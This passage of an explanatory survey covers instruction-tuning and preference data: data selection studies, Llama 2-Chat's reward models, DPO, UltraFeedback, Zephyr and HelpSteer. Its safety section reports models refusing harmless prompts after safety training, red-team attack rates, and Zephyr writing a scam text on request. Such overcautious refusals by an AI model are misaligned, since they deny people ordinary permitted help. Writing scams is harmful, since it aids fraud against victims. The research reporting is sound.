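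| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 77.4 | 36.3 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 80.3 | 33.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4 | 63.0 | 36.7 | 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 |

The subset beat the full pool on judged chat every time. On tests with right answers, it roughly tied with the full pool on the Qwen models and lost by an average of 7 points on Llama, with gaps of 11 points on GSM8K and 12 on IFEval. The two tied on Mistral only because the model trained on the full pool scored 35% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, where every 50,000-example subset scored above 70%. A gap that large looks more like a problem with answer format than missing knowledge. On the other five tests, the full pool led by an average of 8 points.

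Perhaps the Qwen models needed less from fine-tuning because they had already learned more maths and coding in pretraining. Cui and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain why 50,000 examples were enough for Qwen and too few for Llama and Mistral.

The second study, *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), used sample queries and a larger pool. Shu, Zheng and colleagues selected 70,000 and 100,000 examples from the 2 million used to fine-tune Ant Group's 16-billion-parameter Ling-mini-2.0. They found that keeping only the sign of each number in RDS+'s hidden-state averages barely changed the selection, so they modified RDS+ to remove redundancy from those averages.

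| Training data | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| Best modified method, as reported | 83.96 | 83.86 |
| The same method, 512 dimensions throughout | 83.27 | 82.00 |
| The same method, 1,024 dimensions throughout | 82.97 | 83.16 |

Training on all 2 million examples gave 83.25. The method's reported lead over that figure comes from running it with two settings and keeping the better result on each of the four benchmarks. The last two rows are averages recalculated with one setting for all four benchmarks, and they show no real lead. Random selection came within 0.7 points of the full pool with only 3.5% of the data.

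### Why hard examples can make a poor dataset

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested the idea that a model learns most from hard examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three multiple-choice datasets, chosen by five measures of difficulty. These included perplexity and the model's confidence in the correct answer during training, but not IFD. Random samples often did as well as the chosen subsets or better.

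Their explanation is that the hardest examples come from a narrow part of the dataset. To measure this, they sorted the examples into clusters by hidden state and compared each cluster's share of the full dataset, $P$, with its share of the subset, $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The total is zero when the subset has the same proportions as the dataset, and random samples came closest to zero. Accuracy tended to be lower for subsets further from the dataset's proportions, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Subset size may explain some of this, because the correlations mix subsets from 1% to 75% of the data, and small subsets both match the proportions less well and train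 weaker models.

The researchers then chose one example from each cluster. This worked about as well as random sampling on the multiple-choice datasets, and better on some tests when they selected from a varied sample of 50,000 Tülu 3 examples. With 2,500 of those examples, OLMo 2 7B scored 62.6 on MMLU and 48.8 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, both slightly above the scores from all 50,000. It scored 31.8 on HumanEval, below the random sample's 36.5 and far below the 45.9 from all 50,000. MMLU is a poor test of selection here because almost every method scored between 60 and 63 at every size.

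*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* gives another reason to doubt that difficulty is a good guide for choosing examples. In each of two datasets, it compared the hardest tenth of the examples, as measured by IFD, with the tenth that helped a model most when each was shown as a worked example in the prompt. The overlap was 10.1% in one dataset and 14.4% in the other, where chance would give 10%.

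Meta has nevertheless used difficulty to cut its own data. When it announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it had removed more than half of its supervised examples because Llama models had rated them easy. For Behemoth, the largest model, it removed 95%. Meta didn't publish a comparison with random removal, so we can't tell how much choosing by difficulty helped. Its purpose also differed from that of Pandia and colleagues, whose models had no further training after fine-tuning. Meta put most of the remaining effort into reinforcement learning, and said that too much supervised training can restrict what a model explores in that stage.

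### Where the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the pools. RDS+ beat random selection by 10 points on a raw pool that was 94% FLAN and Open Orca, where a random sample contains little maths or code. On Ant Group's pool, which its developers had already balanced, RDS+ and random selection tied. The datasets described as "full" also vary greatly in size. Pandia and colleagues' full Tülu 3 set has 50,000 examples, the same size as the subset that Cui and colleagues selected.

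Evaluation explains more of the difference in results. IFD did worse than random selection in Ivison and colleagues' study, where one test in seven measured chat. In Cui and colleagues' study, where judged chat made up half the score, IFD beat random selection overall on Llama-3.1-8B but scored about a point lower on the tests with right answers.

At least one conflict is harder to explain. On the Ling model, choosing the longest responses did much worse than random selection, averaging 74.2 against 82.6. When Shu and colleagues tried the same rule on Qwen2.5-7B with 40,000 examples from Tülu 3, it came first with 73.6, against 67.6 for random selection. All four tests had right answers, so a judge's preference for long replies can't be the cause. Both the base model and the pool changed, so we can't tell which one mattered.

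### Fewer examples or less training

A smaller dataset usually also means a shorter training run. Three epochs on 50,000 examples is 150,000 examples, counting repeats, while three epochs on Tülu 3 is 2.8 million. When the subset wins on chat, its examples could be better, or the longer run could have pulled the other model too far towards the style of its training data.

Results from random selection hint that this happens. Qwen3-8B scored 38.9 on judged chat when trained on a random 50,000 examples and 33.0 when trained on the full pool. On tests with definite right answers, the random sample led to a score 4 points lower than the full pool did.

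A developer with time for 150,000 training examples could train the model on 50,000 good ones three times or on 150,000 different ones once. Repeating examples allows stricter selection, while using different ones adds variety and gives the model less chance to memorize particular answers. Ivison et al., Cui et al. and Shu et al. each kept the number of epochs fixed when they compared subsets with full pools, so their results don't show which option is better.

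### What size, variety and quality each add

Cui and colleagues ran comparisons on Qwen3-4B that nearly separate these factors. Each used 50,000 examples, and the score is the average of the right-answer and chat results.

| Selection | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Random | 55.5 |
| Random, with quotas favouring longer conversations | 56.6 |
| Highest quality rating, with the same quotas | 58.1 |
| Quality and variety, with the same quotas | 58.9 |
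| Full pool of 939,000 | 57.2 |

Longer conversations added about 1 point, quality 1.5 and variety 0.7. The first and last rows are single runs, and repeated runs of the others varied by up to 0.7 points, so the order of the three contributions is uncertain. "Quality" means DEITA's rating, not a check that the answers are correct. Still, each factor seems to have helped a little, and together they raised the score more than 889,000 extra examples did.

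Size mattered more for particular skills than for the overall score. For Qwen3-1.7B, the overall score rose clearly between 10,000 and 50,000 examples and then nearly leveled off. But with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, no 50,000-example subset of Tülu 3, however chosen, came within 8 points of the full pool on GSM8K or 11 points on IFEval. Variety depends on what the pool contains, because a random sample preserves the variety of a balanced pool but draws mostly from the largest source in a lopsided one.

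Building a good small dataset may also require a very large pool to choose from. Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to select 10,000 training examples for the same model from pools of different sizes. Its GSM8K score rose from 20.9 with a pool of 200,000 examples to 33.9 with a pool of 5.8 million, while random selection stayed at about 17. RDS+ needed 87 GPU-hours to process the pool of 4.8 million examples behind Tülu 3, whereas training on 10,000 examples takes about half an hour on one GPU. The researchers estimated that this extra computation was worthwhile only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more, and that below that number, training on a larger random sample would have been a better use of the same computing power.

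## Llama 2-Chat: what a million human comparisons bought

Llama 2-Chat is the best-documented assistant built on a large amount of private alignment data. Meta released it in July 2023 together with its base model, Llama 2. The paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected the data, but Meta didn't release it. Meta used about half as many written examples as Alpaca did, and more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

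### Setting aside millions of public examples

Meta began supervised training with public instruction data, but found that many third-party datasets lacked diversity and quality, especially for conversation. It set aside millions of these examples and trained instead on several thousand from its own contractors, which gave notably better results. It stopped after collecting 27,540 contractor examples.

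Touvron and colleagues compare this finding to LIMA's, but they don't give scores for either version, and the switch changed the kind of data as well as its quality. They started with FLAN, a public collection of research tasks that had also produced weak chat models in OpenAI's tests and in *QLoRA*. Meta's experience is a reason not to train a chatbot on millions of such tasks, but it provides little evidence about small public sets of conversations. Paying for data didn't guarantee quality either, since the choice of vendor could markedly affect the resulting model.

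The team then closely compared human-written answers with the tuned model's answers on 180 examples. The model's answers were often competitive, and a model has little to gain from more demonstrations that are no better than what it already writes. As a result, Meta put more of its annotation effort into comparisons, although the check was small and Touvron and colleagues don't report how often the human or the model answer was better.

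Meta gives two further reasons for switching to preference data. Annotators vary a lot as writers, and supervised training teaches a model to reproduce their poor answers along with their good ones. People can also recognize answers better than any they could write themselves. Meta made the same switch for safety after only a few thousand demonstrations, because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

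### Fourteen batches of comparisons

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model and chose one. The annotator also rated how much better the chosen answer was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Annotators followed separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they tried to provoke an unsafe answer and then chose the safer of the two responses.

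The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth, as Meta added annotators and they became faster. The last three batches made up 45% of all 1,418,091 comparisons.

Meta also had about 1.5 million comparisons from seven public datasets, more than it collected itself. But over a million of those came from Stack Exchange, and only Anthropic's public datasets had conversations of more than one turn. The conversations Meta collected averaged 3.9 turns. Meta used the public data to get its reward models started and kept some in the final mixture because it saw no harm in it.

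### Two reward models

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals can conflict. For example, an answer explaining how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

The loss was the same as OpenAI's, with one addition:

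$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ depends on the annotator's rating. In one version it was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the rest. If the preferred answer scores 3 points higher, the loss is about 0.05 without a margin but 0.69 with a margin of 3, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Adding the margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but barely changed its overall accuracy.

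Accuracy here means the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator chose.

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

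Many of the pairs were nearly equal and people would disagree about them too, which helps explain why overall accuracy was only 63% when guessing gives 50%. GPT-4, asked to choose the better answer, got 58.6% on the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% on the safety pairs. OpenAssistant's public reward model got 53.8% and 53.4%. Meta's models had an advantage because they had trained on comparisons from the same annotation programme.

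Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on the growing collection to see how accuracy changed with more data. Larger models did better with the same amount of data, and accuracy hadn't leveled off by the end, which they took as a sign that more annotation would help. They also argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better assistant. This is plausible, but they didn't publish results for an assistant trained with fewer comparisons, so we can't tell how much the last few hundred thousand improved it.

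### Why Meta kept collecting new comparisons

A reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on, and the assistant's answers change as it improves. A reward model trained on clumsy answers may rank two good ones poorly, or give high scores to faults that only the newer assistant produces. Touvron and colleagues say that accuracy can degrade quickly for this reason, so they collected fresh comparisons using the latest versions of the assistant before each new round of tuning.

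Meta's annotation records show the same shift. Annotators rated the two answers in a growing share of pairs as nearly equal, because both were now good. Meta had also asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later.

A company that collects comparisons of answers from the model it is training has an advantage that the dataset's size doesn't reflect. Developers who download a finished preference dataset can't get that advantage, although Zephyr, a later open model, competed with Llama 2-Chat using a fixed public set. Meta didn't report how well Llama 2-Chat would have done if the company had stopped collecting comparisons and reused the early batches.

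### Five rounds of reinforcement learning

Meta used the reward models to train five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The first four used only *rejection sampling*, in which the current model generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the next version trains on the highest-scoring answers as if they were demonstrations. Meta sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the selected ones, a form of distillation.

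The last version added *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm, which updates the model as it generates answers. To combine the helpfulness score $R_h$ and the safety score $R_s$, Meta used this rule:

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x, y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s(x, y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Ponzi scheme answer's safety score of 0.21 is above the cutoff, so under this rule it would count as very helpful unless someone had tagged the prompt as risky. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

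According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3. Those models are biased toward Llama 2-Chat because it was trained to score well on them. With GPT-4 as judge, the final version's win rate was lower but still above 60%. Touvron and colleagues left ties out of the GPT-4 win rates, dividing wins by wins plus losses.

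RLHF-V3, which had trained only on answers from RLHF-V2, was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions, so Meta then trained on the best answers from all previous rounds. Some of the gains came from synthetic conversations rather than human comparisons. Meta added these after RLHF-V3 to teach the model to keep following an instruction such as "act as Napoleon". With this training, the model could recall an assigned name or hobby every time through the twentieth turn, compared with only 10% of the time by the fourth turn without it.

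### Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT

People compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. They preferred Llama 2-Chat 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and rated the other 31.5% as ties. Counting ties as half a win gives Llama 2-Chat a win rate of about 52%.

That small lead depended on the setup. Both models received the same opening instructions, written for Llama 2-Chat. When Meta removed them for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%. The prompts also included no coding or reasoning tasks. The base model solved 29.9% of HumanEval's coding problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, so the comparison left out a skill in which Llama 2 was well behind. The Berkeley study of imitation models had a similar gap.

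The 34-billion-parameter version won more than 75% of comparisons with Vicuna-33B, whose training data came from ChatGPT conversations. But Vicuna started from the older LLaMA, so some of that lead may come from better pretraining.

Comparing Llama 2-Chat with its own base model avoids that problem. At 70 billion parameters, post-training reduced the share of toxic text on one test from 24.6% to 0.01%. It raised the share of truthful and informative answers on another from 50.2% to 64.1%, compared with 78.5% for ChatGPT. Both changes reflect all of Meta's post-training, not just the human comparisons.

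With URIAL's prompt, the untuned Llama 2 70B got about the same grades for single answers as Llama 2-Chat, so those grades are little help in measuring what the million comparisons added.

### How much safety data?

Touvron and colleagues tested how the amount of safety data affected the model. They trained six versions on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As measured by Meta's reward models, safety improved substantially as the safety data increased, while average helpfulness stayed about the same.

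Meta wrote 210 harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. As safety data increased, needless refusals on these prompts rose from 15% to 27%, a change the average did not show. The model trained on all the safety data mistook the sweet for crack cocaine and gave advice on addiction. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, needless refusals remained rare, at about 0.05%.

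Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that much less data was enough to change what a model refuses. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, they added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca and trained LLaMA 7B on the mixture. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe answers, so the data depended on OpenAI's private alignment work. Without the safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 substantially reduced harmful answers and had no clear effect on general benchmarks. With 2,000, the model was needlessly cautious in over half of its replies to 50 safe prompts.

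The share of safety data in the training mixture may matter as much as the number of safety examples. A thousand examples made up about 5% of Bianchi and colleagues' mixture, but would have been 0.1% of Meta's. When Meta asked its models for insulting jokes for a comedy roast, the versions trained on 1,000 and 10,000 safety examples wrote them. The version trained on 25,000 declined and offered gentler jokes. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that a few hundred examples might have little effect in a much larger training set.

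Bianchi and colleagues tested their model on direct requests and expected expert attackers to get around its refusals. Meta had more than 350 people search for such attacks and used their findings in further training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful attack prompts each person wrote per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse obviously harmful requests, but much of Meta's effort went into finding unusual attacks.

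Newer tests on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, show the same pattern with even smaller sets. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that training on 40,000 examples cut attack success rates from 19–38% to at most 2.5%. Training on 700 of those examples gave about the same protection, but selecting them required the full set. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training on 10 harmful prompts paired with refusals approached or surpassed the safety results from 1,000 examples. But the models learned stock refusals and often gave them in response to harmless requests.

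Safety training can greatly increase needless refusals. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 1.6% of harmless prompts before safety training. After training with STAR-1 or SafePath, two published methods, it refused 36.4% and 41.2% respectively. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that training on short, standard refusals can also substantially weaken a model's reasoning.

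### What the data cost

Meta didn't publish a budget for Llama 2-Chat. In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Nathan Lambert gave rough estimates, based mainly on staff and data costs.

| Model | Estimated post-training cost | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, early 2023 | Well under $1 million | Instruction tuning only |
| Llama 2, mid-2023 | $10–20 million | 1.4 million comparisons, RLHF and safety work |
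| Llama 3.1, mid-2024 | Over $50 million | Similar preference data, larger models and a team of about 200 |
| Tülu 3, late 2024 | Over $1 million | No purchased human data |

Lambert put the price of one human comparison at $5 to $20. At that price, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost $7 million to $28 million, which is consistent with his figure for Llama 2. A comparison by a model costs less than a cent, so the same number would cost under $15,000.

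Two more recent spending figures are far above the estimate for Llama 2, though neither is one laboratory's full budget. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor, which hires experts to train and evaluate models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from AI model developers, and it includes evaluation work and Mercor's own margin. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate, reported in November 2026, that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. An undated analysis by ddkang, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argues that human data for post-training now probably costs more than the computing.

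According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), demand in China has also moved from labels to tasks, simulated software environments and programs that check the results. Sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. Buyers now test whether a purchase improves the model, and blacklist suppliers whose data is messy.

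### Few demonstrations, many comparisons

Meta collected about 51 comparisons for every demonstration. Its 27,540 demonstrations support the view that a chatbot doesn't need millions of human-written examples, but they were only the start of its supervised data. In each round of rejection sampling, the model generated new answers, and a reward model trained on the comparisons selected which ones to train on. An outsider who copied the 27,540 demonstrations would still lack the comparisons and the reward model.

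## Zephyr and HelpSteer: small public preference datasets

Meta collected new comparisons for each version of Llama 2-Chat, which few outside groups could afford to do. Most open projects instead use a fixed set of comparisons, usually between answers that other models wrote. Direct preference optimization (DPO) made this much easier in 2023, because it needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on about 64,000 public comparisons, soon outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on MT-Bench.

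### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one training step can replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning of RLHF. Their derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Moving the reward inside the penalty's logarithm gives, for a single prompt $x$,

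$$\max_\pi \; -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This is largest when $\pi$ is proportional to the denominator, so the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would require a sum over every possible response, so the formula is no use directly. But it can be solved for the reward:

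$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The standard preference model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the log probability of response $y$ under the model being trained, minus its log probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Putting the model being trained in place of $\pi^*$ then gives the DPO loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

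$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] \big)$$

Here is a made-up pair, with $\beta = 0.1$ and natural logarithms of each response's total probability:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Value inside $\sigma$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −48 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After training, case A | −45 | −53 | 1 | 0.31 |
| After training, case B | −55 | −63 | 1 | 0.31 |

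Before training, the model gives the rejected response the higher probability, but the loss depends only on changes from that starting point. In case A the preferred response gains 5 and the rejected one loses 5, a relative change of 10, which $\beta$ scales to 1. In case B both responses become less likely, but the relative change is also 10, so the loss is the same. DPO therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will produce more answers like the preferred one.

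The derivation works for any fixed set of pairs, but Rafailov and colleagues expected the responses to come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For pairs from another source, they recommended first fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses, to bring it closer to whatever model generated them.

### UltraFeedback: GPT-4 as the annotator

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, the dataset that Zephyr used. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources, including ShareGPT and FLAN. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, from GPT-4 to Alpaca 7B, and had each write an answer. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that answers in one style could vary in quality and a reward model couldn't rely on style alone.

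GPT-4 graded the four answers together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It followed a written standard for each score and gave its reasons. The scores yield about 340,000 preference pairs.

To check GPT-4's grading, the researchers had three students judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. These figures count ties as a third verdict, so guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 was about as reliable as another student and much cheaper. But UltraFeedback isn't independent of proprietary alignment data, because GPT-4 supplied every label and wrote some of the answers.

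The researchers trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and other public preference data, then used it to train UltraLM, a chat model based on LLaMA 13B, with reinforcement learning. UltraLM's average win rate on three chat benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, with GPT-4 as judge and counting only outright wins. Its average on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by only 1 point. It still trailed GPT-3.5-turbo on maths and code, which the researchers thought might be due to its base model and a lack of relevant data.

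### Zephyr against Llama 2-Chat

In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face first fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. After training on the full set, the model made capitalization mistakes and opened answers with remarks such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when a user asked how to clean a car. The researchers then filtered the set to about 200,000 conversations.

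Zephyr was trained with DPO on pairs that matched UltraFeedback's highest-graded answer to each prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 7.34 | 90.6% | 61.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.84 | | 55.4% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.7% | 69.8% |
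| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.94 | 89.4% | |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 95.3% | |

The AlpacaEval column uses the original version, which does not correct for length. Zephyr beat Llama 2-Chat on MT-Bench but was slightly behind on AlpacaEval and well behind on MMLU. When Tunstall and colleagues broke the MT-Bench results down by category, Zephyr was competitive with proprietary models in several categories but much worse in maths and coding, where earlier models trained on ChatGPT's outputs were also weak.

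The two models started from different base models, so comparing them can't show how much Meta's 1.4 million preference comparisons helped. The comparison also leaves out safety, which accounted for much of Meta's work. Tunstall and colleagues didn't train Zephyr for safety, and when they asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one requesting bank details and added a disclaimer.

Mistral 7B Instruct is a fairer comparison because it has the same base model as Zephyr. Mistral tuned it on public instruction data, so Zephyr's half-point lead suggests that Zephyr's training recipe was better, but doesn't show how public data compares with private data.

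The researchers also tested each stage of training separately, using one pass through the data for each:

| Training on Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without SFT, Zephyr didn't learn the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns after it had answered a question. Training it to imitate UltraFeedback's best answers lowered its MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores, while using the same answers as the preferred half of each pair in DPO raised its MT-Bench score. One pass of DPO raised its AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The final model trained on the pairs three times, which brought its AlpacaEval score to 90.6%.

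Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 as a judge favours models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong. This is a serious problem for Zephyr because GPT-4 picked the preferred answers for training and then graded the model's test answers. DPO trained the model to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, so we should expect GPT-4 to grade it higher whether or not people would agree.

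Human checks of UltraLM, a model trained on the same GPT-4 labels, are somewhat reassuring. On 266 test pairs, human majorities preferred UltraLM's answer 64.3% of the time, averaged over the three benchmarks, and GPT-4 preferred it 67.3% of the time. But the two differed widely on one benchmark, where the human figure was 46.3% and GPT-4's was 61.0%.

### HelpSteer2: 10,000 pairs with human labels

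NVIDIA went back to human annotators, partly because OpenAI's terms restrict commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues took most of their prompts from ShareGPT but discarded ChatGPT's replies. NVIDIA's models wrote 86% of the new responses. Human writers and Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, wrote the rest. The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

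About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly. NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped pairs on which people still disagreed, discarding about half the annotations in total. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79. Part of that rise came from clearer instructions, but removing ratings that disagreed also raises agreement automatically.

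Nathan Lambert estimates that each human comparison costs $5 to $20. At that price, three judgements on each of 10,681 pairs would cost roughly $160,000 to $640,000, not counting the discarded ones. That is a small fraction of what Meta's collection would cost at the same prices, but far more than model labels cost. For Tülu 3, a later open assistant, GPT-4o graded answers to 271,000 prompts for about $10,000.

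To test the data, the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3 70B on four public datasets. They then scored the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which the better response is known.

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| OpenAssistant | 79.1% |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer, NVIDIA's first version | 66.1% |

HH-RLHF has more than ten times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, yet it produced a much worse reward model from the same base model. NVIDIA's first HelpSteer did worse still, although its annotators followed similar guidelines. Each response had only one rating, and a single, weaker model wrote them all. Any of these differences could explain why HelpSteer2 did better. On tests taken from older preference datasets, however, HelpSteer2 scored 66.5% and HH-RLHF 68.8%, so HelpSteer2's advantage depends on the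 kind of answers being compared.

### Matching Llama 3 70B Instruct

Wang and colleagues next built assistants from Llama 3 70B and compared them with Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Meta made from the same base model. Meta says it used over 10 million examples. Wang and colleagues claimed that their assistants matched or exceeded Meta's with 10,000 preference pairs and 100,000 SFT conversations, about 1% as much data.

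| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 34.4% | 41.1% | 61.8% |
| NVIDIA: SFT only | 7.96 | 32.9% | 39.6% | 60.3% |
| SFT, then DPO on HelpSteer2 | 8.04 | 30.7% | 41.8% | 63.2% |
| SFT, then PPO | 8.13 | 33.2% | 39.9% | 56.3% |
| SFT, then SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 29.9% | 39.1% | 59.1% |

SteerLM 2.0 is NVIDIA's own method, which trains a model to produce answers with chosen ratings. None of the four NVIDIA models matches Meta's on every benchmark, so the claim holds only if a different one can be chosen for each. The researchers also used MT-Bench to pick checkpoints, which favours their models on that test. Still, the gaps are small, and this comparison is a better test of private data than Zephyr because NVIDIA's and Meta's models share the same base model.

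The preference pairs deserve less credit than the headline suggests. SFT alone brought the model within 0.2 points of Meta's on MT-Bench and 2 points on Arena-Hard. About 93% of the SFT conversations were synthetic, mostly generated by an already aligned version of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. The 1% figure includes the SFT conversations but not the data used to align Nemotron-4. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that Meta might also have distilled its assistant from a larger model.

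After SFT on OpenAssistant's volunteer conversations instead, the model scored only 6.75 on MT-Bench and 9.8% on Arena-Hard. Further training with the HelpSteer2 reward model raised these scores to 7.44 and 19.2%. A good reward model helped a weak starting point more than a strong one, but it didn't make up for the difference in SFT data.

### Do more comparisons still help?

In 2025 NVIDIA released a dataset about four times as large, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Its 40,476 comparisons cover general requests, science and engineering, code in 14 programming languages, and conversations in 13 languages besides English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators for science subjects needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people compared each pair and explained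 their choice in a sentence or two. At Lambert's prices, three judgements per pair would cost $0.6 million to $2.4 million, and specialists probably charge more.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on different parts of the data. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are newer, harder tests than RewardBench, where the best models had scored above 95%.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
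|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, relabelled as preferences | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, all | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
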